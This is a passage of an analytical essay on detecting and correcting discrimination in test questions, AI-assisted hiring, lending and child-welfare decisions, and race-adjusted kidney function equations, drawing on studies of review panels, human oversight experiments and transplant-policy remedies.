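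By then ETS regretted the agreement. Its president, Gregory Anrig, said in 1987 that he had "made a mistake" in approving it, partly because ETS had thought it was settling a dispute about one exam and had not foreseen that legislators in Wisconsin, Massachusetts and California would introduce bills to extend the rule. ETS also thought the rule depended on a faulty premise, that gaps on questions come mainly from bias. When the parties settled, its general counsel had called inferring bias from a gap an "unwarranted inferential leap". Shapiro and colleagues reply that the rule doesn't depend on any assumption about bias and only avoids gaps that serve no purpose.

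In the same year, ETS began using DIF statistics on insurance exams outside Illinois and on its teacher exams. It sent flagged questions for "intensive additional review", so people still made the final decision.

### What matching by total score can hide

Shapiro and colleagues objected to both parts of this replacement. They objected to the statistics because the total score is calculated from the same questions that are under suspicion. Suppose faulty wording lowered Black candidates' rate of correct answers by 10 percentage points on every question of an exam. Their total scores would also be 10 percentage points too low, so the method would compare them with white candidates who knew less. The two groups would then do about equally well on each question, and the method would flag nothing. It can detect a question that is more biased than the rest of the exam, but not a bias that all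 the questions share.

Ordinary quality control can even increase such a bias, because developers prefer questions that correlate strongly with the total score. In an example from Shapiro and colleagues, two groups know a subject equally well, and 80 of an exam's 100 questions measure that knowledge fairly. The other 20 also favour one group. Those 20 add to the differences in total scores, so they tend to correlate with the total more strongly than the fair questions. A developer who keeps the questions with the highest correlations will keep more of the biased ones in each new version.

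Lenders face the same difficulty when past decisions have distorted the labels. An expert might help in either case, because someone who reads a question or knows how a bank kept its records doesn't depend on the total score or the label. But that requires experts who can recognise bias by reading. Shapiro and colleagues also objected to this part of ETS's plan, calling the review subjective and without standards. They thought that in many cases, perhaps most, nobody could detect bias that way.

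### Panels that almost never find a reason

Decades later, ACT, which runs another American college entrance exam, reported something very similar about its own panels. It checks every new question for bias before trying it out on students. It then calculates DIF and sends flagged questions to content experts of both sexes and various ethnic backgrounds, who look for a cause, such as a subject more familiar to one group. Lin and Steedle (2020), in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, write that "practically none of these reviews identify reasons that items might be biased", and some of the flagged mathematics questions contain only numbers and symbols.

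One explanation is that there was usually nothing to find. Lin and Steedle examined 10,204 questions that ACT had tried out in 2019 and 2020. The method flagged about 6% of them when comparing men with women, and about 6% when comparing white with minority students. A significance test at the usual level wrongly flags about 5% of sound questions, so Lin and Steedle conclude that most of the flags could be due to chance.

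Their own results suggest that chance explains less than that. When they simulated English exams with no biased questions, the method flagged fewer than 4%, because a flag requires a difference of some size as well as statistical significance. The figure for mathematics was slightly higher. If 4% of the real questions were false alarms, about a third of the flags would be genuine, or some 200 questions in each comparison. The direction of the flags also suggests that chance doesn't explain them all. Among mathematics questions with slight to moderate DIF by sex, 116 favoured men and 54 favoured women, whereas chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers.

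Even genuine DIF may not be bias, and some of it may arise because ACT matches students by sorting them into only ten score bands. Within a band, the group with the higher average may still be slightly stronger, which would make ordinary questions appear to favour it. Even so, a panel that finds reasons for almost none of several hundred flags is probably missing some.

ACT drops any question with moderate to large DIF, whatever the experts think. It can keep a question with slight to moderate DIF if the experts find no reason for bias and the question has no other fault. The experts hardly ever find such a reason, so nearly all of these questions pass the review. Shapiro and colleagues complained in 1989 that developers never said whether a flagged question needed a reason to be kept or a reason to be dropped. ACT does say, and it favours keeping questions with slight to moderate DIF.

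Lin and Steedle have practical reasons for this. ACT needs many new versions of its exam, and if too many questions about one reading passage fail, it loses the whole passage. Stricter flagging rules would reduce false alarms but miss more biased questions. In simulations where a tenth of the questions were biased, the method already missed 19% to 44% of the biased ones, depending on the conditions.

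### Reviewers tested against a key

Nobody can check whether ACT's panels judged correctly, because nobody knows which of the flagged questions are really biased. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing reviewers on questions whose flaws they have classified beforehand. *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees* (Engelhard, 1999) used this method to test 39 members of a working review committee. After some training, they examined 75 questions for eight kinds of cultural flaw, such as unfairly favouring one sex, and eight kinds of technical flaw, such as a factual error. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and the differences between reviewers were significant. They were better at recognising cultural flaws than technical ones.

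These percentages need careful interpretation, because a reviewer who never objected to anything would be 90% accurate if nine out of ten of the correct verdicts were "no flaw". Engelhard also compared the reviewers' answers with a classification of the questions made in advance, not with the results of candidates who had taken them. The study therefore shows that trained people can apply shared definitions fairly consistently, but not that the flaws they recognise make a question harder for anyone.

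The training and the fixed list of flaws may explain part of the contrast with ACT's panels, but the tasks also differ. Engelhard's reviewers had to recognise flaws from a list, while ACT's experts have to explain why a particular question was harder for one group. A reviewer could do the first well and still be unable to explain any of the questions ACT flagged.

### Looking for stereotypes and looking for causes

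Review forms have partly directed experts to the wrong features. *Item Bias Review* (Hambleton and Rodgers, 1995) gives reviewers nine sample questions about fairness. Six concern how a test portrays people, such as whether it shows members of a group in a wide range of roles or refers to them with the same titles as everyone else. Only three concern whether some candidates are less likely to know the material or the vocabulary. Demeaning stereotypes are worth removing because they may offend candidates or put them off. But many badly written portrayals won't change who gets the answer right, and many questions that are harder for one group don't portray anyone.

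Hambleton and Rodgers note that some researchers think judges can assess a question's fairness in this sense but can't detect bias. They recommend asking about both, and add a list on content, language and format. Clearer review forms like these should help when the cause of a problem is visible in the question itself. One of their examples asks pupils to compare the weights of several objects, including a football. Girls were less likely to have handled one, and a reviewer who considered that possibility could easily spot the problem.

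Most reviewers would miss the problem in another of their examples, which asked pupils to pick the object whose name begins with the same sound as "hand". The right answer was "heart", but Black pupils chose "car" more often than others did, because "hog" was slang for a car. These pupils understood the task but used a different word for the car. A reviewer who knew the slang could explain this choice after seeing it, but might well not have predicted it from the question alone. Panels would probably do better if they saw each group's wrong answers along with the flag.

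Some causes of DIF do not show in any single question. Lin and Steedle describe research by Freedle and Kostin on verbal questions, in which Black candidates did better than matched white candidates on hard questions and worse on easy ones. Freedle and Kostin suggested that the easy questions tended to use concepts less familiar to minority candidates. An expert reading those questions individually might find nothing wrong with any of them. An earlier study asked students to think aloud while they solved verbal analogies, and found that Black students were more likely to use certain strategies, such as word association. A recent paper, *Exploring the Evidence to Interpret Differential Item Functioning via Response Process Data*, argues that DIF is hard to interpret from scores alone, and also uses data on how people arrive at their answers.

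ACT's way of grouping students makes its experts' task harder still. To get large enough samples, ACT combines all minority students, of whom about 43% are Black, 37% Hispanic and 17% Asian. A question that was harder for Black students and easier for Asian students might show no DIF. When the combined group does show DIF, the panel has to find something these students share, although they may have no language or culture in common.

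Reviewers can also err by finding reasons too easily, since anyone who knows that a question was harder for women can probably think of an explanation. To guard against this, a researcher can mix flagged and unflagged questions without telling the reviewers which are which. De Graeff, Groenvold and colleagues (2010), in *Interpretation of differential item functioning analyses using external review*, searched for studies that had done this and found relatively few, most of them in education. They also describe their own case, in which bilingual reviewers judged a translated health questionnaire without knowing the statistical results. Translation suits expert review better than most subjects, because the reviewer can compare two texts and look for words whose meaning changed.

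ACT's experts know that every question they receive has been flagged, yet they almost never suggest a cause, so hindsight is not the problem there.

### Test questions and lending models

Reviewers of exam questions can't directly observe how a candidate thinks, but reviewers of a lending model can use a program to change one input and record exactly how the score changes. They therefore don't have to guess whether the model counted short employment against an applicant.

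The loan officer still has to guess why short employment predicts default, and whether the reason is the same for women and men. The explanation of the model doesn't cover this, because the answer depends on borrowers' lives. She is in much the same position as ACT's panel, except that she may have met the borrowers. Her experience should help with causes that people in lending talk about, such as seasonal work in the town, but it will help less with a pattern that is only faintly visible across thousands of loans.

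Exam reviewers have a clearer standard than loan officers do. The test's developers have written down what it should measure, and the panel only has to judge whether a question measures something else. A lender has no such document for fairness, and the loan officers at the Italian bank disagreed about the gap between nationals and non-nationals. Engelhard's reviewers differed significantly in accuracy even with training and a fixed list of flaws, so a bank should expect its officers to disagree about models too. The bank could at least find out how much the verdict depends on the officer by giving several officers the same set of explanations without letting them confer.

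The two kinds of review differ most in how easily reviewers can replace what they object to. An exam developer with a large stock of questions can drop a doubtful one and use another on the same topic, without ever finding out what was wrong with it. A lender who drops income has nothing equally good to put in its place. But a lender can often train several models that are about equally accurate and differ in their gaps between groups, and could choose among them as ETS chose among questions. Shapiro and colleagues suggested that claimants could present the Golden Rule procedure in court as a less discriminatory alternative. The main objection to that procedure, that it favours questions which measure less, would carry less weight if the models really were equally accurate. The lender would still have to decide whether to minimise the raw gap or the gap among applicants with the same income,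 and these can rank the models in opposite orders, as they did the two exam questions.

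## Do professionals correct discrimination when they can?

In case-by-case oversight, the professional who sees the model's advice also makes the decision, so she can correct discrimination herself. Exam panels, by contrast, advise the test's developers, who decide what to do. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on case-by-case oversight. Such oversight works only if professionals override the right recommendations, and studies of bankers, recruiters and child-protection workers have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

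### Twelve pairs of applicants

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this with hiring and lending professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

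From these results the researchers trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" AI used the same inputs except gender and nationality. The researchers removed those two after standard software for reducing bias didn't work well enough for both at once. "Fair" here means fairness through unawareness, so the AI could still have used proxies for them.

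In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Everyone saw the same six facts about each applicant. Those with an AI also saw an overall grade and a grade for each fact, from − − to + +, based on the feature attribution method LIME. Users of the generic AI read in their instructions that relying on it might lead them to discriminate by gender and nationality, while users of the fair AI read that relying on it would prevent this.

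The AI's dependence on protected attributes was much easier to see than in most of the experiments with lay people, where a proxy could hide it. In the sample screen that Gaudeul and colleagues show, the two applicants have the same income and interview score, and the AI gives their education the same grade. One gets a better overall grade for being male, German and younger. To correct the AI, a user only had to disregard the rows for gender and nationality. The only difference left would have been a small one in the grades for age.

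Participants overrode both AIs very often, but no more often when the AI used gender and nationality. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when ignoring the grades would have given about 50%. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the instructions had told them which one might discriminate.

The fuller account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), reports that without any AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. A German had about a 53% chance against an Italian, though this difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but Germans still preferred Germans, even though the AI ignored nationality.

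The generic AI strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, and it shifted participants' choices towards both groups. Italians fared worse even though participants were free to override the AI. The result for gender is less clear. The conference paper reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. According to the fuller account, the generic AI reduced the bias against men, and the clear reversal came from male participants. Both accounts indicate that the generic AI influenced decisions about gender, but the conference paper alone may give the impression that it harmed women more consistently than it did.

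Before the task, the researchers asked participants how important each characteristic was. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% called nationality irrelevant. These preferences also influenced participants' choices, about equally whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. This eases the worry that a fair AI would help prejudiced users discriminate more precisely, but it also means the fair AI did not restrain them.

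The experiment's participants were professionals, but the task made little use of their expertise. Those who decided alone picked applicants who performed no better than randomly chosen ones would have. Recruiters have no special knowledge of how income or age relates to adding up numbers, and loan officers rarely decide on six facts. The results are good evidence that having a job title and getting a warning don't make people correct discrimination, but weaker evidence about what loan officers do when they know their customers.

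### What the reviewers were paid for

Each recruiter earned four points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants got right, and each lender earned whatever one of theirs paid back. A hundred points were worth €4.30. Nobody earned anything for treating applicants equally. The table compares how the applicants whom participants chose performed with how the AI's preferred applicants would have performed:

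| | Chosen without AI | Chosen with fair AI | Chosen with generic AI | Recommended by fair AI | Recommended by generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to lenders | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done for recruiters | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

A lender who always followed the discriminatory AI would have earned about 5 points more than one who always followed the fair AI, and a recruiter about 14 more. Participants therefore had an incentive to follow the discriminatory AI, even though the warning gave them a reason to resist it. The researchers kept no separate test data, so both AIs may look better here than they would with new applicants.

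Still, money explains little of the participants' behavior. Anyone who cared only about earnings should have followed either AI almost every time, but participants did so far less often. The sums were also small, since 14 points were worth about 60 cents.

The researchers held follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants. The interviewees put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination.

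Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 participants. But the pressure they described would probably be stronger at work than in the experiment, because a real employer sets targets and decides on promotions. This adds to the objection that a loan officer works for one of the parties. She may recognise that a recommendation is unfair and still think it isn't her place to refuse it.

### Overrides at a child-protection hotline

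The best evidence in favour of case-by-case oversight comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. People there call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and the county's workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each child from 1 to 20. Its first version used county records to predict whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Workers saw the higher of the two resulting scores, and for a family with several children they saw the score of the child at highest risk.

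Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with those that would have followed from the tool's scores alone. They assumed that every child who scored 15 or more, the tool's high-risk range, would have been investigated. They excluded reports on which the workers had no choice. Under the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

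The county then sent the researchers better data, in which it had removed many duplicate records of the same child. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (2015–16) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
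| Workers with the tool (2016–18) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held up, but the first row of the table shows that the workers' gap was almost the same before they had the tool. They prevented a disparity that full automation would have created, but they could have done much of that by carrying on as before. The table doesn't show that they became fairer or that they were looking for discrimination in the scores.

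The hypothetical rule is also stricter than the workers were. On the corrected figures, it would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated 47%. A stricter policy can produce a wider gap without being more biased, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. The tool marked its highest scores as "mandatory" investigations, which covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. A rule that investigated only those children would have been far more lenient than the workers, yet its gap would still have been 11.7 points. In the original data, the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 upwards.

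Cheng and colleagues also compared the workers' decisions with the tool's. In the original data, the two differed for more than a third of the children of each race. For 22.3% of Black children, workers declined an investigation that the tool would have started, and for 13.1% they started one that it would not have. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and, by subtraction, about 19.4%. The disagreements therefore lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 9 percentage points and raised it for white children by about 2. Not all of the disagreements were deliberate overrides, because a technical fault gave workers the wrong score for some children until December 2017, and a medium score carried no clear recommendation.

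### What the hotline workers knew

In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. The workers said the score gave too little weight to the allegation, which they had just heard on the telephone. One family scored 20, the maximum, because of its long history with public services. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant.

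Several workers thought the tool scored families who used public services too high, because privately insured families leave fewer records with the county. Black families tend to have more contact with those services, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if nobody thought about race. One supervisor said the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers did consider race, to allow for bias in who gets reported. One gave the example of a white boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had known about the problem for years without reporting it.

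This is close to the role that supporters of expert review imagine for domain experts. The workers knew how the records arose and used that knowledge to discount an input that reflected poverty more than danger. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the interviews took place three years after the decisions and concerned a later version of the tool. The workers may also have been partly wrong about how benefits affected the score. The county's documentation states that for 45% of families, receiving benefits went with a lower score than similar families got without them. A supervisor replied that other records common among poor families could still raise the score.

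A narrower gap isn't necessarily fairer either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in investigation rates could be justified if children in one group faced more danger. It would help to know whether the workers' decisions were more accurate than the tool's, but the data can't settle that. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate in the original analysis and 2 points less accurate in the corrected one. Both figures are based on later reports and foster placements, and an investigation affects whether those happen. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about whether the workers or the tool were more accurate.

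Later critics object to the standard itself. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research on how child-protection agencies watch some families too closely and make arbitrary decisions about them, and how these biases then become embedded in tools such as Allegheny's. A worker can spare a family by declining a needless investigation, but the reports and records that raised the family's score remain in the system.

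Evidence from elsewhere shows that professional discretion can reduce or increase racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with Albright's study of bail hearings, in which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judges' departures from the recommendations made bail decisions more racially unequal than the algorithm's advice, and more unequal than judges' decisions before the algorithm was introduced. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The score seems to have corrected the workers' judgments, perhaps because they could see that a Black child with a low score was as safe as other children with low scores.

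### Warnings in a parole experiment

If professionals don't spot discrimination unaided, a warning beside each recommendation might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* by asking 48 lay Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people profiled in the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes, so race and sex didn't help predict who would reoffend.

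Participants decided some parole cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated. For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the difference between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average difference fell from 27 percentage points without advice to 14 with the recommendations and charts, and they conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

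However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and a measure of this kind shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Someone who ignored race and tossed a coin for each candidate would still rarely deny exactly as many Black candidates as white ones. With *m* candidates from each group, the expected difference is

C(2m, m) / 4^m,

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of 2m. For four candidates from each group this is 70/256, or 27.3%. The comparison with the actual results is striking:

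| | Decisions per person | Average racial difference found | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The participants did better than coin tosses, predicting reoffending correctly about 60% of the time, and the difference expected from chance would be somewhat smaller if they denied parole to many more or fewer than half of the candidates. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation run before the study ruled out a significant effect from the unequal numbers. But the racial differences match those expected from coin tosses so closely that the study provides almost no evidence that the charts reduced racial bias. The differences between men and women fell similarly, from 22.9 to 11.7 points, and were below the coin-toss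 figure in every condition.

The study's other results also suggest that the charts changed little. Overall accuracy stayed the same, and participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the charts and 57% with them, not a significant difference. They could hardly have used the warnings to find bad recommendations, because the charts came from a random-number generator. A repeat of the study should give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and use an AI that really is biased.

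### Why the bankers and the hotline workers differed

The most convincing explanation is that the hotline workers had information the model lacked. The Joint Research Centre gave its AIs only the facts that participants would see, so participants who overrode them had no extra information to draw on. Participants believed they could judge people case by case better than an AI, but the experiment gave them almost no information about each person. Loan officers are more like the hotline workers if they have met the applicant, and more like the experiment's participants if they approve online applications from a screen.

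The order of work may matter too. In Allegheny, the caseworker assessed the family and made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then reviewed both. To close a case that the tool had marked as mandatory, the supervisor had to document the reasons. Supervisors did so for 21% of these children. Workers also discussed difficult reports across their desks. The bankers and recruiters saw the applicants and the grades at the same time, decided alone and gave no reasons.

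Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The warning in the experiment that the AI might discriminate came without instructions on what to do about it. An employer could write a rule, for example that nobody may use the grades for gender and nationality to choose between two applicants. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment tested neither remedy. There is some evidence that preparing reviewers beforehand helps. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that biased recommendations altered people's decisions in a résumé-screening experiment with 528 participants. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias,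 according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Different incentives probably contributed. The hotline workers earned nothing from a family's score and described their aim as child safety, while the bankers were thinking of their employer. But incentives can't be the main explanation, because bail judges don't profit from detaining anyone either, and their discretion widened the racial gap.

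The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), regards oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that standard, whether oversight in Allegheny was effective depends on the comparison. Workers using the tool did much better than the tool alone would have done, and about as well as they had done without it.

### Overriding a decision and judging a model

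None of these studies asked professionals to judge a model's general reasoning before it was used. The bankers could reject an applicant whom the generic AI preferred, but they couldn't tell anyone that it should stop using nationality. Someone reviewing the model before use would have more time, would see its general pattern instead of one pair of applicants, and could object without giving up a promising candidate. So neither the poor results from case-by-case oversight nor the good results from Allegheny show whether expert review before use would work.

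The Joint Research Centre's experiment offers a hint, because gender bias was lower with the fair AI, which researchers had designed to leave out gender before any applicant appeared. The generic AI still influenced choices despite a warning and the freedom to override it. But researchers, not recruiters or bankers, decided to leave gender out. Only 17% of the professionals called gender irrelevant and only 10% called nationality irrelevant, so many of them might have kept both. However, they were asked about their own preferences, not about what a model should use.

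Changing the model also does not change its user's biases. German participants still favoured Germans even though the fair AI did not take nationality into account.

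## Race in medical formulas: expert bodies that changed their verdict

Medical specialists have had a say in what their formulas use, unlike the bankers and hotline workers, who could only depart from a model's advice. Many of the formulas that guide treatment are short published equations, and several included the patient's race because specialists had judged that it belonged. American kidney specialists reversed that judgement in 2021, and lung specialists followed in 2023. Both changes affected enough patients for researchers to measure some of the results.

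### How race entered the kidney equations

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size. Doctors can measure it by injecting a tracer and timing how fast the kidneys clear it. This takes hours, so they usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Failing kidneys leave more creatinine in the blood, but muscular people also produce more of it, so two patients with the same reading can have different kidney function.

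*How Bias Persists*, from Brigham and Women's Hospital, describes a 1999 study of 1,628 people with kidney disease that produced a widely used equation. About 80% of the participants were white and 12% were Black, and the researchers grouped everyone else with the white participants. They found higher creatinine levels in the Black participants and explained this by writing that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". They had not measured anyone's muscle mass, and they cited three small studies for the claim.

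The resulting equation raised every Black patient's estimated GFR by 21.2%. A 2009 successor, named CKD-EPI after the group that developed it, raised it by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

The experts had made two factual claims, one much better supported than the other. They had observed that creatinine was higher on average in Black participants. They had only guessed that muscle was the reason, so the equations used race as a proxy for muscle, which nobody had measured. Later research only partly supports the guess. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* cites an American study in which adding measures of body composition cut the bias that the race term was correcting from 20% to 3.3%. But *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* describes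 dialysis patients whose creatinine still differed by race after researchers adjusted for the water inside their cells, a stand-in for muscle. Asian patients in that study had almost the same creatinine levels as Black patients, yet the equations included no adjustment for Asian patients.

### One blood test and two results

For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

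estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

A 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 has an estimated GFR of 18.4 without the last term and 21.4 with it. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20. This man would qualify if he were white, but if he were Black he would have to wait until his unadjusted estimate fell to 20 / 1.159 = 17.3.

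A kidney specialist told HCPLive that laboratories typically printed two numbers, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Anyone reading the report could therefore see, without an explanation method, that the formula used race, but a physician couldn't tell from it whether the adjustment was right for a particular patient.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, estimated the resulting delay. They recalculated the yearly results of 1,616 Black adults with kidney disease with and without the race term. During the study, 462 people fell below 20 with the term and 589 without it. The median time to reach that point was 13.9 years with the term and 12.0 years without it, a difference of 1.9 years. These figures are for when patients would have become eligible for a kidney, which may differ from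 when they received one.

The study also included direct measurements for 311 people whose GFR was between 15 and 45. The race term made their estimates 3.1 points too high on average, while leaving it out made them 1.7 points too low. The experts' adjustment made the estimates less accurate for patients close to the transplant threshold, with a measured GFR between 20 and 25. Their estimates were 5.1 points too high with the race term and 1.3 too high without it.

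### What the task force chose

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race in the equations. Its members included kidney doctors, pharmacists, geneticists, biostatisticians and laboratory specialists, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that patients also took part and that the task force heard testimony from trainees and members of the public. It identified 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five. One of its two chairs said in the American Society of Nephrology's announcement (2021) that the chosen approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor".

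The simplest option was to delete the race term from the 2009 equation, as some hospitals had already done. Another was to refit the equation by recalculating all its coefficients from the same data without race. The refitted equation gives estimates between those for Black and non-Black patients, and how close they are to either group's depends on how many Black people are in the data. For the 55-year-old man it gives 19.8, whatever his race, so he qualifies for the list.

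The CKD-EPI group compared these options with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median errors:

| Equation | Black participants | Everyone else | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
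| 2021, refitted, with cystatin C added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that the kidneys remove, and fewer laboratories test for it.

Among the equations that use only creatinine, the one with the race term had the smallest difference between the groups on one measure. The equation refitted without race had a smaller difference on another, the share of participants whose estimate was within 30% of their measured GFR. That share was 87.2% for Black participants and 86.5% for the others, compared with 85.1% and 89.5% for the equation with race. The comparison therefore did not show that removing race made the estimates more accurate overall, and someone had to choose which errors to accept and for whom.

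The task force recommended the refitted creatinine equation for immediate use in every American laboratory. Its final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022), gives four reasons: the equation leaves out race, its developers used data from a diverse population, its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on one group, and every laboratory could adopt it at once. The reason about harms is a judgement of fairness, and it probably had a large influence on the decision. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C and for investment in methods that are accurate without race.

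Overestimating kidney function can hide disease. Underestimating it can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead to a false diagnosis or make a doctor withhold a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that deleting the race term would classify 981,038 more Black adults as having at least moderate kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. The refitted equation has a smaller effect on Black patients but also changes everyone else's results. Its developers projected that it would classify about 620,000 more Black adults and 3.15 million fewer other adults as having chronic kidney disease.

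Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a larger projection, in which 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis. He argues that the old formulas were already fair because they gave Black and non-Black patients the same treatment recommendations for the same measured GFR. That is nearly true in the data used to develop the 2009 equation, where the equation had no bias in either group. In the later comparison, however, it overestimated Black participants' kidney function, and Zelnick and colleagues found a larger error near the transplant threshold. His objection is still serious for anyone who defends the change purely as a gain in accuracy.

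### Giving back the waiting time

Changing the equation did not restore the years that some patients had already lost on the waiting list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, required race-neutral estimates from 27 July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to search old records and restore lost time. A candidate qualifies if the hospital has registered them as Black and can document an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment. The remedy uses race explicitly because the old equation delayed patients on the basis of race.

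Boston physician Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in March 2026. According to HealthDay, it covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black, and 21,119 received extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, close to the delay Zelnick and colleagues had estimated. After the policy began, the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then levelled off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). By June 2025, 7,484 of the people with restored time had received a kidney.

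The rate for other patients did not change significantly, and some physicians took this as proof that helping Black patients had not disadvantaged anyone else. But when the supply of kidneys is fixed, moving one person up the list must move somebody else down, and *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports Khazanchi's caution that more kidneys had become available in those years.

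A hospital can correct the formula for all patients at once, but it can restore lost waiting time only to those with earlier laboratory records, and many patients got none back. In the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings were modified, according to CU Anschutz. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital and found that 109 had time restored, while 104 lacked the necessary records. Some patients have no earlier tests because they learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail. Khazanchi worries that the policy favours people who had regular care.

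### Experts in 2026 still use different equations

European laboratories have not followed the American task force. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation for laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients. In the American comparison, deleting the race term in this way produced the largest error for Black participants. The federation's reason, that Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population, fits the average European patient but does little to help Black patients.

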